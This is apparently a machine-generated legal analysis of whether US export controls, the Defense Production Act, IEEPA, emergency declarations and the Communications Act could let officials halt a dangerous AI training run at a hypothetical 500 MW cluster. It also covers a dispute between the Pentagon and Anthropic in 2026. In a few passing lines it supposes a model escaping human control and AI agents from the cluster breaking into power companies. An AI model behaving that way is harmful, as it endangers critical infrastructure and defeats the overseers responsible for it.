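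The need to act early also supports the government's position. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026), a lobbyist who works on AI policy contrasts two approaches. Officials could control a model only if it gives an adversary a new capability, which was essentially Anthropic's position, or they could control any model with a sufficiently dangerous capability, even if adversaries can get that capability elsewhere. The second approach could cover nearly every advanced model. But a government cannot take back a capability after it has spread, so waiting for proof that the capability is new may mean acting too late.

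These arguments justify a narrower letter than the one Lutnick sent. A control on the weights, including copies that foreign employees handle, would probably be lawful if the department had real evidence of a risk from foreign intelligence services. The ban on all foreign use probably went beyond the Act. The argument about evasion would also justify banning American users, because a spy can borrow an American's account as easily as a Canadian's.

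A company that sued would still start at a disadvantage. Congress exempted the department's work under the Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging a federal agency's decision. The company could still argue that the department had violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers, but the Supreme Court emphasized in 2025 that the second argument rarely succeeds. The license requirement would normally stay in force while the judge considered the case.

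### Training at home

If the department sent the same letter about a model in training on an owned cluster, the company would have to keep the saved copies away from its foreign engineers, but its American engineers could keep working on the same machines. Training creates new weights on chips in the United States, so it doesn't send anything abroad or release anything to a foreign national. Copying the weights from one American data center to another isn't an in-country transfer either, because that term covers only transfers within a foreign country.

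Rozenshtein points out that a control on weights may lock out some of the foreign researchers who are best able to fix the problem that worries the government. It might not stop a training run, though, because large runs are highly automated. During 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips, Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions, but its staff had to intervene significantly only three times. A company with enough American staff would probably lose a few hours or days while it changed passwords and reassigned work. But if almost everyone who understood the training software were on a visa, the run might fail at the next serious fault.

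The Act also lets the department restrict what Americans do, anywhere in the world, in a few fields, including nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, and support for foreign military intelligence. To use this power against a domestic training run, officials would have to connect the engineers' work to one of those fields. A general worry that the model might escape human control would not be enough.

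BIS weakened its own legal position on model weights in November 2026. In January 2025, a Biden administration rule had created a classification, 4E091, for the weights of advanced AI models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a new rule removed the classification on November 19. Weights therefore no longer have their own entry on the control list. BIS can still send an is-informed letter about them, since the military intelligence regulation also covers unlisted items, but it has to justify each letter separately.

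Export controls do give officials leverage. A developer that earns much of its income from foreign customers could lose those sales for as long as a license requirement lasted, and might stop a training run to get the requirement lifted. The Act doesn't authorize officials to demand a halt in exchange for a license to sell some other model, and the developer could challenge such a demand. But it might well accept the demand, just as Anthropic decided not to sue.

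### Denial orders and smuggled chips

BIS has stronger measures for companies that break export law. A temporary denial order bars a company from taking part in exports and bars others from exporting to it. BIS can issue one without hearing the company if the order is necessary to prevent an imminent violation. The first order can last up to 180 days, and BIS can renew it.

A longer denial order nearly destroyed ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment that depended on American chips. The Commerce Department imposed the order in April 2018 because ZTE had broken an earlier settlement. Within a month, the company said it had stopped its main operations. The department lifted the order in July, after ZTE paid a $1 billion penalty and put another $400 million in escrow.

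An American developer would be less vulnerable at home. A supplier in Texas that sells chips to a data center in Tennessee isn't exporting them, so the developer could keep buying parts and running its machines. The order would damage its foreign business, including any clusters it was building abroad. BIS would also need evidence of an imminent violation of the export rules, such as signs that the owner was ignoring a letter and letting foreign engineers keep access to the weights.

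According to a Justice Department forfeiture complaint, it is a crime to willfully violate the export rules, or to attempt or conspire to do so. Individuals face up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Civil penalties are roughly $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. In 2025, the Texas company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips that they had illegally exported or tried to export.

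These penalties protect against chips leaving the country. A developer that bought its chips lawfully and installed them in an American data center has not diverted them, and the export rules do not cover how it uses them there.

### Clusters abroad

Export law gives the government more control once the chips are in another country. Every advanced American chip in a foreign data center got there through an export or reexport. If the shipment needed a license, BIS could attach conditions on who may use the chips and for what, and an owner who breached those conditions would break export law. Another rule forbids anyone to use, service or sell an item knowing that it was involved in a violation, so an owner who knew of the breach could not lawfully keep running the chips.

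BIS could in principle write a license condition for AI safety, such as a requirement to pause training when an official asks, though its existing conditions are mostly about keeping chips away from China. It can also suspend or revoke a license without notice, which stops further deliveries but doesn't physically switch off machines that have already arrived. If the owner kept them running, American officials would have to rely on the host country or on penalties against the owner's business in the United States.

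The November rule tightened control over foreign data centers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting computing in third countries. A new section of the regulations, 744.24, requires a license for advanced chips if the exporter knows that a data center will use them to provide more than a certain amount of computing to companies based in China, Russia or other countries under a US arms embargo, or in Macau. The requirement also covers computing provided to companies whose ultimate parent is based in any of these places.

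The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates this to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. With cooling and other equipment, 750 H100s draw about 1 MW, a tiny fraction of the power draw in the worked case.

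The rule can apply to chips that are already in place. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if a foreign data center starts renting too much computing to such a company, the owner or operator needs authorization for the change of use. Data centers already serving these customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. BIS can also impose the requirement on a company by is-informed letter.

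In this rule, BIS mostly avoided the legal problem it had in June. It controls the chips, which plainly left the country, and uses that control to limit who can rent them, so it didn't have to claim that renting computing is itself an export.

An American developer that trains its own models abroad is largely outside the new section because it isn't providing computing to a Chinese company. The rule also added license requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempted qualifying American companies that report their shipments. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for some preapproved companies. A developer that used one of these exceptions might have no license on which BIS could have placed a training condition.

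### The worked case under an export letter

Suppose the Commerce Department sends the owner of the 500 MW cluster an is-informed letter naming the model in training and all its saved copies. The letter takes effect that day. The table assumes the department reads its powers as broadly as it did in June.

| Activity | License needed? | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| US engineers continue the run at the cluster | No | Carry on |
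| Foreign engineers work with the saved copies | Yes | Remove their access the same day |
| Foreign customers use the finished model | Yes, though the owner could dispute this | Block them, or withdraw the model |
| US customers use the finished model | No | Serve those whose status it can verify |
| The owner copies the weights to a data center abroad | Yes | Keep the run in the United States |

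The training run would probably resume at full power after a short interruption. If the owner refused to remove the foreign engineers, the government could prosecute or ask a court to enforce the license requirement. The owner could end that case by removing the engineers, without stopping the run.

The letter would help officials most in the situation in the last row. It would make moving the weights abroad without a license a crime, which an order that only closed the site or cut its power would not do. The owner could still rent machines in another state.

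## Does the Defense Production Act allow an order to stop?

The Defense Production Act (DPA) applies to work inside the United States, so it avoids the main weakness of an export letter. It also lets the president interfere with how a company uses its own machines. But Congress designed it to get things made for national defense, and it does not plainly authorize officials to ban an activity for being dangerous. To stop a training run with the DPA, officials would probably have to claim that the military needed the computers for something else.

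### Orders, allocations and information

Congress passed the act in September 1950, soon after the Korean War began. Title I lets the president require a company to accept a government contract and perform it before its other work. Such a contract, called a rated order, carries a delivery date and one of two ratings, DO or the more urgent DX. The Defense Department places roughly 300,000 rated orders a year, mostly for ordinary military supplies. The company charges its usual price, and customers delayed by the order cannot win damages from the company. In 1976, an appeals court threw out a $24.5 million verdict for Eastern Air Lines, whose new jets had arrived late partly because military orders for the Vietnam War came first.

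Title I also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he considers "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The act's definition of a facility covers almost any building other than a home, a farm or a church, so it includes a data center. Under the Commerce Department's rules, an allocation order can reserve part of a company's capacity for future rated orders, limit how much of a material goes to a particular use, or require a company to stop making something. The department can use allocation only if rated orders would not meet the defense need or would severely disrupt the economy.

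Before using Title I to control "the general distribution of any material in the marketplace", the president must make findings, including that the material is scarce and essential to national defense. The statute requires these findings only for such controls, so an order to a single owner probably wouldn't need them. However, the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes them as a condition for using Title I at all.

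Title III lets the government pay companies to expand production, which would not help stop a training run. Title VII lets the president demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony when he needs information to administer the act. Willfully ignoring a Title I order or a demand for information is a crime, but the maximum penalty is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The government can also ask a judge for an injunction, enforceable through contempt.

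### In force until December 11

The act is in force in early December 2026, but most of its powers expire on December 11. They were due to expire on September 30, but a short-term funding bill extended them through a clause in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), the August text of part of the bill. The president signed the bill on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). He used the act again on October 22 to allow financial incentives for oil production and refining, as The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reports.

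Congress will probably extend the act again. CBS News reported on November 30 that another short-term funding bill appeared inevitable, and that the White House had suggested one lasting until March 31 (*Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*). Such a bill would be an obvious place to extend the DPA. But Congress has let the act lapse before, most recently in October and November 2025. An earlier lapse, which began in 1990, lasted through the Gulf War, and President George H. W. Bush reproduced some of the act's provisions by executive order (Mehra 2025, *Executive Orders on AI*).

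A longer-term bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the act to September 2031 but let the president use Title I's priority power only to address a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026, but as of August the Congressional Research Service had found no companion bill in the Senate. If H.R. 7688 passed, officials who wanted to place a rated order for an AI company's computers would first have to persuade the president to declare an emergency.

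### Orders that stopped work

The government has used allocation powers to prohibit business activities. In October 1942, the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close under wartime powers much like those Congress later put in Title I. It wanted their miners and equipment for copper and other war metals. In October 1950, officials used the new DPA to ban the construction of bowling alleys and other places of entertainment, which saved steel and copper. In April 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the DPA to stop companies from exporting certain masks and gloves without its approval.

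The government issued all of these orders to redirect scarce resources, not because it thought gold or bowling was dangerous. A training run also uses scarce chips and electricity, so officials could plausibly order the owner to stop it and give the capacity to the military. An order that left the machines idle would be much harder to defend, because idle chips don't supply the military with anything.

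The government's best reply is that the act's definition of national defense includes homeland security and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration". If agents from the cluster were breaking into power companies, closing the building would protect critical infrastructure. The Commerce Department's rules also say that an allocation order can forbid the use of a facility. Presidents have read the act broadly. Trump used it in 2020 to keep meat plants open, and Joe Biden used it in 2022 to increase the supply of infant formula. Mehra argues that both went beyond the statute, but no court struck either order down.

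Those orders at least aimed to increase the supply of something. To uphold a ban on a dangerous training run, a judge would have to read a power to distribute scarce goods as a power to close dangerous businesses. The Supreme Court has become reluctant to read old statutes that way. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it said that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress for a decision of great economic and political significance. The government could answer that closing one cluster is minor compared with regulating a whole industry. It would still struggle to explain why a statute about production covers a closure, and under *Youngstown* it could not rely on the emergency alone.

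### Buying up the owner's capacity

The Defense Department could block the owner's run without explicitly ordering a stop, by placing a rated order for so much of the cluster's computing capacity that none was left for the run.

Suppose the 500 MW cluster in the worked case has 375,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, or 750 per megawatt. The dangerous run uses 250,000 of them and has 60 days left. Of the rest, 75,000 serve customers and 50,000 run smaller experiments. The government wants the computing for 60 days and pays $2 per chip per hour, a plausible price for a very large order. The Commerce Department's rules require the owner to change its schedule only as much as the rated order requires, so it can give up its less important work first.

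| Chips ordered | What the owner gives up | When the run finishes | Cost to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | The experiments | After 60 days, as planned | $144 million |
| 125,000 | The experiments and customer service | After 60 days, as planned | $360 million |
| 250,000 | The same, and half the run's chips | After 90 days | $720 million |
| 375,000 | Everything | After 120 days | $1.08 billion |

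The government would have to buy a third of the cluster before the run lost any chips. Buying all of it to delay the run by 60 days would cost more than $1 billion, and the owner could use that money to rent machines elsewhere and finish the run. A rated order wouldn't forbid this, because it only requires the owner to supply computing.

The agency that places the order must pay for it from its own budget. Congress provided $1 billion for all DPA programs in its 2025 budget law. The current short-term funding law also generally bars the Defense Department from starting activities that had no funding the year before, according to the Congressional Record (2026). The department could perhaps treat the purchase as part of an existing AI program, if that program had enough money left.

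A rated order is also fairly slow. A company normally has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order, though an order for emergency preparedness can require an answer within hours. If the owner refused, the government would need an injunction.

### What the owner could argue

The owner of a cluster has a defense that a cloud provider lacks, because the provider sells machine time to outsiders. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company can reject a rated order for something it produces only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. A developer that uses its machines only for its own models could say that it has never sold computing time. If it has sold some, the rules normally require it to accept rated orders only up to the amount or share it sold. Even if serving a model to customers counts as selling computing, which is doubtful, the owner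 in the worked case would have to supply only 75,000 chips, and the training run would continue at full speed.

However, the Commerce Department can direct a company to accept such an order anyway, and the statute lets the president require performance from anyone he finds capable of it. The exception would therefore probably only delay a determined government.

The owner would also question whether the military needed all 375,000 chips, because the rules forbid using a rated order to get more than the government needs or to get it sooner than needed. An order for the whole cluster soon after the owner refused to stop would look like a pretext, as an emergency pollution order would. The Pentagon AI chief's statement in the NAACP's case is some evidence of a real need for computing, which might justify buying part of the cluster. To justify buying all of it, the department would need a very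 large job ready to start, such as weapons simulations, and engineers who could run it on the owner's machines.

The company could get a DPA order reviewed in court more easily than an export letter. Congress exempted DPA regulations from the usual rule-making procedures, but it did not exempt the Commerce Department's decisions from ordinary judicial review. Judges would still defer to the military about its needs, but much less so if the purchased chips sat idle.

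### The 2023 reporting duty

The government has used the DPA on AI developers twice, but neither time to stop their work. In October 2023, President Biden used the act's power to demand information in an executive order on AI. He told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 calculations, a threshold above almost every model that existed then. These companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model weights and how the models performed in safety tests. Companies also had to report the location and total computing power of any cluster that could perform more than 10^20 calculations per second.

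The worked case would have exceeded both thresholds. At peak speed, 375,000 H100s can perform about 3.7 × 10^20 calculations per second. If the dangerous run used its 250,000 chips at 40 percent of their peak speed, it would pass 10^26 calculations in about 12 days.

Mehra, then a Yale law student, argues in a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center that the reporting duty exceeded the statute. She accepts that the information power is broad, but argues that the president can use it only to administer the DPA, which aims to keep critical goods and services available, and that AI was not in short supply. The order's stated concerns included discrimination, disinformation and lost jobs, which she considers too remote from national defense. She would require a concrete connection between the reports and defense, a test she takes from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), an appeals court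 decision about an executive order on government contractors.

The case for the reporting duty is stronger than Mehra allows. Her examples of remote concerns come mostly from the order's general principles. The section that created the duty was narrower. It aimed to verify that safe and reliable AI was available, including for national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure. The DPA also lets the president collect information to study whether American industry can support the military, and the Commerce Department has long used this power to survey industries such as shipbuilding. The armed forces were already buying AI, so officials had good reason to ask how secure and reliable it was. Mehra herself thinks the president could lawfully make AI companies disclose security weaknesses in order to guard against foreign adversaries, and those disclosures would cover some of the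 same information.

Her argument is stronger against a permanent reporting system than against an occasional survey. The Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports in September 2024, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. No court ruled on the reporting duty.

Officials could use a reporting duty to learn where a training run was taking place and how the model had performed in tests, but they could not use it to stop the run. The Justice Department would need this kind of information as evidence to ask a judge for a temporary restraining order.

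### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

In February 2026, the Defense Department threatened to use the DPA to gain broader use of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the department and was the first developer of advanced AI to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Anthropic did not allow the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, but the department demanded "all lawful use".

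On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei until the end of that week to agree. Hegseth threatened that if Anthropic refused, he would use the DPA to make it supply Claude without the limits, or declare the company a supply-chain risk. Amodei refused and pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was essential to national security and the other that it was a danger.

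A DPA order might well have failed. The Commerce Department's rules let a company reject a rated order if the buyer won't meet the company's regular terms of sale, or if the company doesn't supply the product. Anthropic could have argued that its limits were regular terms, and that a Claude retrained to ignore them would be a new product. The government would have said that it was ordering a model it already used. Hegseth chose the supply-chain designation instead and never tested the question.

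Trump and Hegseth announced on social media on February 27 that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. On March 3, Hegseth issued a formal decision under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which lets agencies exclude risky suppliers from certain purchases. His department gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in work for the department. Hegseth also designated the company under a separate defense procurement statute. Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts and got opposite results.

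In California, Judge Rita Lin struck down the designation under the defense procurement statute on August 27. That statute concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and she held that it did not cover a company enforcing its contract in good faith. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that she also found the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her as writing that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic". Her permanent injunction blocks only the designation under that statute.

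The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld the other designation by two votes to one on September 25. The supply-chain act covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military's version after delivery, but according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court found it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not this kind of risk under the law. Her reading seems better, because developers train nearly every commercial model to refuse some requests, so the majority's definition could cover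 almost any of them.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On November 18, the government opposed a rehearing, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because the circuit had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The designation remains in force unless a court or the department changes it (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*).

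If Hegseth designated the owner in the worked case, the company could lose military business, but the training run would continue, because the supply-chain act limits only what the government and its contractors use in government work. Hegseth's social media post in February went much further and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. A ban like that could badly hurt an owned cluster, because its chip suppliers and internet carriers may well be military contractors and would then have to stop serving it. But neither procurement statute gives the government the power to ban all business with a company.

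## What does declaring a national emergency add?

Declaring a national emergency gives the president no general power over private companies. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a declaration activates emergency powers that Congress has written into other statutes, and the president must name the ones he intends to use. To stop a training run this way, he needs a statute that covers it. The main candidates deal with foreign threats, foreign equipment and communications networks, so his power to stop the run depends heavily on whether anyone abroad has a stake in the cluster.

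### What a declaration does

The president declares an emergency by sending a proclamation to Congress and publishing it in the Federal Register. The Act doesn't define an emergency or require any particular findings. Researchers have counted 150 statutory powers that a declaration may unlock, many with conditions of their own (Kranz 2026, *One year of Trump's “Energy Emergency” in Context and in Court*). A declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Congress can end one sooner, but the president can veto the attempt. In 2019, Trump vetoed two attempts to end the emergency he had declared to pay for a border wall.

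On January 20, 2025, for example, Trump declared an energy emergency, blaming high prices and inadequate supply, and told agencies to use any emergency powers they had to speed up energy production. The Interior Department then offered energy companies environmental assessments in about 14 days, when they can normally take a year. It approved a uranium mine in Utah 11 days after announcing that the mine would get this faster review. The declaration didn't authorize the mine. The department relied on its own regulation for urgent decisions, and Kranz doubts that the regulation covers a project like this.

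Judges have been reluctant to decide whether an emergency exists. One ruled in 2020 that Congress had given him no standard for judging the border declaration. But they do check whether the government has stayed within the statute it is using. In 2023, the Supreme Court did not question the Covid-19 emergency, yet it held that a power to "waive or modify" student loan rules did not let President Biden cancel $430 billion of debt.

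In the Michigan coal plant case, the energy declaration also survived, but it wasn't enough to uphold the Energy Department's order. "You can say there's an 'energy emergency' as much as you want," Ted Kelly, a lawyer for one of the groups that won, told Grist in *A federal judge just told Trump there's no ‘emergency'*. He added that what officials can do depends on the facts and the law.

Fifteen states have more directly challenged the energy declaration and the fast permits that followed it (Climate Case Chart's *Washington v. Trump*). At a hearing on October 20, 2026, the judge was still considering whether to dismiss the case. The judge would have to decide how courts should treat one directive that leads to "hundreds of agency decisions", a problem the judge raised at the hearing (Riley, 2026, *States' Suit Over Trump Energy EO Sparks Broader Questions*).

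An existing emergency declaration helps only if it covers the relevant threat and invokes the statute the president wants to use. The energy declaration, for instance, does not invoke the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), so a president who wanted to use IEEPA against a training run would need a new declaration, which he could sign the same day.

### A foreign threat and a foreign interest

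IEEPA, which presidents mostly use for sanctions, is the strongest candidate. It lets the president "prevent or prohibit" the use or transfer of property and other dealings in it. An order forbidding a company to use its chips for a named training run would fit those words, but it would also have to meet two conditions about foreign involvement.

The first is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. The president can use the act only to deal with that threat. If officials fear that an American company will lose control of its model, the threat originates inside the country. They would have a better argument if they feared that Chinese spies would steal the weights, because stopping the training run would leave less to steal. Judges might not look closely at the president's description of the threat, but they could still ask whether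 the order dealt with it.

The second condition is that a foreign country or a foreign national has "any interest" in the property. This condition can be easy to meet. In December 2001, the Treasury froze the assets of the Global Relief Foundation, an Illinois charity that it suspected of supporting terrorism. The charity argued that as an American corporation it owned its property outright. A federal appeals court disagreed in 2002, holding that a foreigner's beneficial interest is enough even when an American organization has legal title. The freeze took effect while the Treasury was still investigating, which IEEPA expressly allows.

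The court was dealing with a charity whose money was meant to help people abroad, so it didn't settle how small a foreign stake in an AI company could be and still count. Taken literally, "any interest" might include stock options held by one engineer on a visa. A judge would probably reject that reading, because a shareholder doesn't own the company's machines. The Treasury is also more restrained in practice, automatically treating a company as blocked only if sanctioned people own at least half of it.

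American owners have constitutional defenses too. In 2011, another appeals court held that the Treasury should have obtained a warrant before freezing an Oregon charity's assets. An AI company could make the same argument, though a warrant might delay the government by only a few days.

### The exemption for information

Congress has barred presidents from using IEEPA to directly or indirectly regulate imports or exports of "information or informational materials". The exemption covers publications, films, photographs and similar works in any format. Harvard Law Review says an AI model and its answers are arguably informational materials, and notes that Legion LegalTech made this argument in its suit over the letter to Anthropic.

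TikTok used the exemption successfully in 2020. Trump had ordered a ban on dealings with its Chinese owner, and the Commerce Department planned to stop American companies from distributing the app or hosting its data. The government said it was regulating business transactions, not videos. A federal judge blocked the first restrictions hours before they were due to take effect, and the rest in December, because they would indirectly stop people from sharing information across borders. Congress later passed a separate law to force a sale.

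The exemption would give an AI company a good defense if the president ordered it to stop serving a model to foreign users. The defense isn't certain to work, because IEEPA sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services. It is weaker against an order to stop training. The company could argue that such an order indirectly prevents exports of what the finished model would have written, but an unfinished model has no foreign users yet.

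### The tariff ruling

In February 2026, the Supreme Court narrowed IEEPA by ruling six to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that the act does not let the president impose tariffs. Trump had relied on his power under the act to "regulate" importation. The majority said that regulating something does not ordinarily include taxing it, and that no earlier president had read the act to allow tariffs in the nearly 50 years since it passed.

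The Court's tariff ruling weakens the case for a halt order less than it might seem, because the act contains the words "prohibit" and "use" but not "tariff." The Court also contrasted tariffs, which raise revenue, with the prohibitions the act allows, and it declined to set out the full limits of the president's power over imports.

Another part of the opinion is more helpful to an AI company. The majority described the act's powers as tools for "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". An American company training a model on its own machines in Tennessee or Texas is not a foreign actor and is not obviously engaged in foreign commerce. Its lawyers would say that having a minority foreign shareholder doesn't change this.

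The justices disagreed about how skeptical to be of broad emergency powers. Chief Justice John Roberts applied the approach of *West Virginia v. EPA* and saw no exception for emergencies, but only two colleagues joined that part of his opinion. Three others reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way. As under the DPA, the government could also argue that closing one cluster is too small a matter to trigger Roberts's stricter approach.

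The government lost the tariff case, but only after collecting tariffs for months. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that lower courts ruled against the government in 2025 but paused their own decisions, which kept the tariffs in effect until the Supreme Court ruled. Trump announced the worldwide tariffs on April 2, 2025, more than ten months before the final decision. A training run halted for that long could easily miss its deadline. TikTok, by contrast, got relief in court before its ban began, so the outcome for an AI company would depend heavily on the first judge.

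### Foreign equipment inside the data center

In May 2019, Trump used IEEPA to issue Executive Order 13873, which lets the commerce secretary prohibit the purchase, installation or use of information and communications technology that poses an undue or unacceptable risk, such as sabotage. The order applies only if a company under a foreign adversary's control or jurisdiction designed, made or supplied the technology. The Commerce Department's list of adversaries includes China and Russia. There must also be a foreign interest in the property involved, which can come from a supply contract.

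The order is a poor fit for a training run itself. Harvard Law Review points out that its purpose is to control imports. The danger has to come from the foreign technology, and an American model running on American-designed chips doesn't qualify. Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, but Taiwan is not on the list.

But a cluster contains more than AI chips. Thousands of optical transceivers, small devices that turn electrical signals into light, carry data between the machines, and Chinese companies are major suppliers. If the secretary found that one supplier's transceivers were a sabotage risk and banned their use, the owner might have to disconnect much of the network. Chips training a large model must exchange data constantly, so a training run would stop or slow sharply until the owner found replacements. A ban on Chinese software that managed the cluster could cause a similar interruption.

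The owner could keep training if it replaced the equipment, and it might already have spares from another supplier. It could also argue that it had paid for the transceivers in full and that no foreigner still had any interest in them. That argument is weaker if the supplier still provides software updates or warranty repairs.

The Commerce Department normally gives the companies 30 days to respond to a proposed ban. It can skip this process when national security requires, but it has used its power to impose bans cautiously. In 2024, it banned Kaspersky, a Russian cybersecurity company, from selling its antivirus software in the United States or updating it after a transition period. The department did not penalize customers who kept using the copies they had. Banning continued use at one data center, days after its owner refused to stop training, would be a much less cautious use of the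 power.

### The 2026 order on grid equipment

On August 26, 2026, Trump declared another emergency, over foreign-made equipment in the bulk-power system, which is the high-voltage part of the grid and the power plants that keep it reliable. The order, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (White House, 2026), revives and expands one from his first term, according to the law firm Pillsbury. It applies to suppliers with ties to any of 24 countries, including China (Martin, *Trump Bans More Power Equipment*, 2026).

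The main prohibition covers only deals that began after August 26. Under a separate provision, the energy secretary can order an owner to disconnect, replace or remove equipment already in service if he finds that it comes from a covered supplier and poses an unacceptable risk. He must first consider reliability, safety and whether secure replacements are available, and he can phase in the requirement. Fox Business' *Trump order could force US utilities to replace foreign power equipment* describes the possible cost for utilities, but a data center with its own high-voltage substation could face the same order.

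In the worked case, a Chinese-made transformer in that substation would be the most likely target. If the secretary ordered the owner to disconnect it, the site could lose its 200 MW from the grid. Replacing a large transformer often takes two years or more, so the owner probably couldn't restore the supply before the run was due to finish. The turbines would still provide 300 MW.

The order covers turbines and backup generators only when they are used in bulk-power substations, control rooms or generating stations. It limits the bulk-power system to the transmission network and the generation that the grid needs for reliability. Private turbines that supply one data center may therefore not be covered, and diesel generators beside the computer halls almost certainly are not. The Energy Department has until December 24, 2026, to publish rules that should clarify the coverage, according to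 McGuireWoods (2026).

The provision on installed equipment may be legally vulnerable because, unlike the ban on new deals, it does not restate IEEPA's requirement of a foreign interest in the property. An owner that had paid for its transformer years ago could argue that the equipment now belonged entirely to an American company and that IEEPA no longer covered it. The government would probably point to any maintenance contract or remote access the manufacturer still had as a continuing foreign interest.

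### Closing radio and wire facilities

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. 606) applies even without a foreign owner or supplier. It lets the president close communications facilities and remove their equipment, but the conditions differ for radio and wire.

| | Radio | Wire |
|---|---|---|
| What the president must proclaim | War, a threat of war, public peril, disaster or another national emergency, or a need to preserve neutrality | War, or a threat of war, involving the United States |
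| What he must consider it necessary for | National security or defense | National security and defense |
| What he can close | Radio stations, and certain devices that could guide navigation from more than five miles away | Any facility or station for wire communication |

An ordinary national emergency would therefore be enough to shut down a data center's satellite dish, and perhaps its wireless network. This would rarely matter, because large data centers send nearly all their traffic through fiber-optic cables. AI chips also emit faint radio waves, but the chips don't count as devices under the radio power because nobody could navigate by those waves from five miles away.

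The wire power could do more damage. Congress added it in January 1942, weeks after Pearl Harbor, and the president would have to proclaim at least a threat of war to use it. A worrying test result at an American company is not a threat of war, but an AI-assisted attack by a foreign military might be, and a court would be slow to second-guess the president on that question.

The next difficulty is whether a data center is a "facility for wire communication". The act defines wire communication as the transmission of writing, signals, pictures and sounds by wire, cable or a similar connection, including all facilities and services "incidental to such transmission". Fiber-optic cables, and the routers that connect a data center to the internet, clearly fit this definition. In 2010, senators sponsoring a cybersecurity bill argued that section 706 already gave the president nearly unchecked authority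 to close such networks during a threat of war.

The computers are a harder case. The government could argue that a server answering a user's question is part of the transmission, because it receives a message and sends one back. The company would reply that the transmission is incidental to the computing, not the other way around, because people pay for the answer and the cable only delivers it.

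A training run fits the definition even less well. Its chips exchange signals over cables inside the building, but a very literal reading that could make the whole cluster a wire facility would also let the president close any office with a computer network. A 2005 appeals court decision also weighs against that reading. The Federal Communications Commission had required television sets to obey a copy-protection signal, relying on the act's similar language about equipment incidental to transmission. The court held that the commission's authority did not extend to what a television did after the transmission ended. On that reasoning, section 706 might cover the data while it travels into the cluster but not the training that follows.

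If a court limited the order to the cables and routers, users would lose access to the models deployed at that site, but engineers in the building could continue the training run on data already stored there.

### The worked case with two owners

Suppose first that the 500 MW cluster has an American owner whose shareholders and lenders are all American. Its foreign engineers receive salaries but no stock, and it has paid for all its equipment, none of which comes from a covered country. The president declares an emergency over the dangerous run and orders the owner to stop it.

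The order would probably fail in court. IEEPA would not apply, because no foreign country or national has an interest in the property, and the danger comes from inside the country. Neither equipment order would cover the site. Under section 706, the president could close its radio links, but he could not close its fiber connection without a threat of war. Like President Truman in *Youngstown*, he would have an emergency but no statute authorizing his order.

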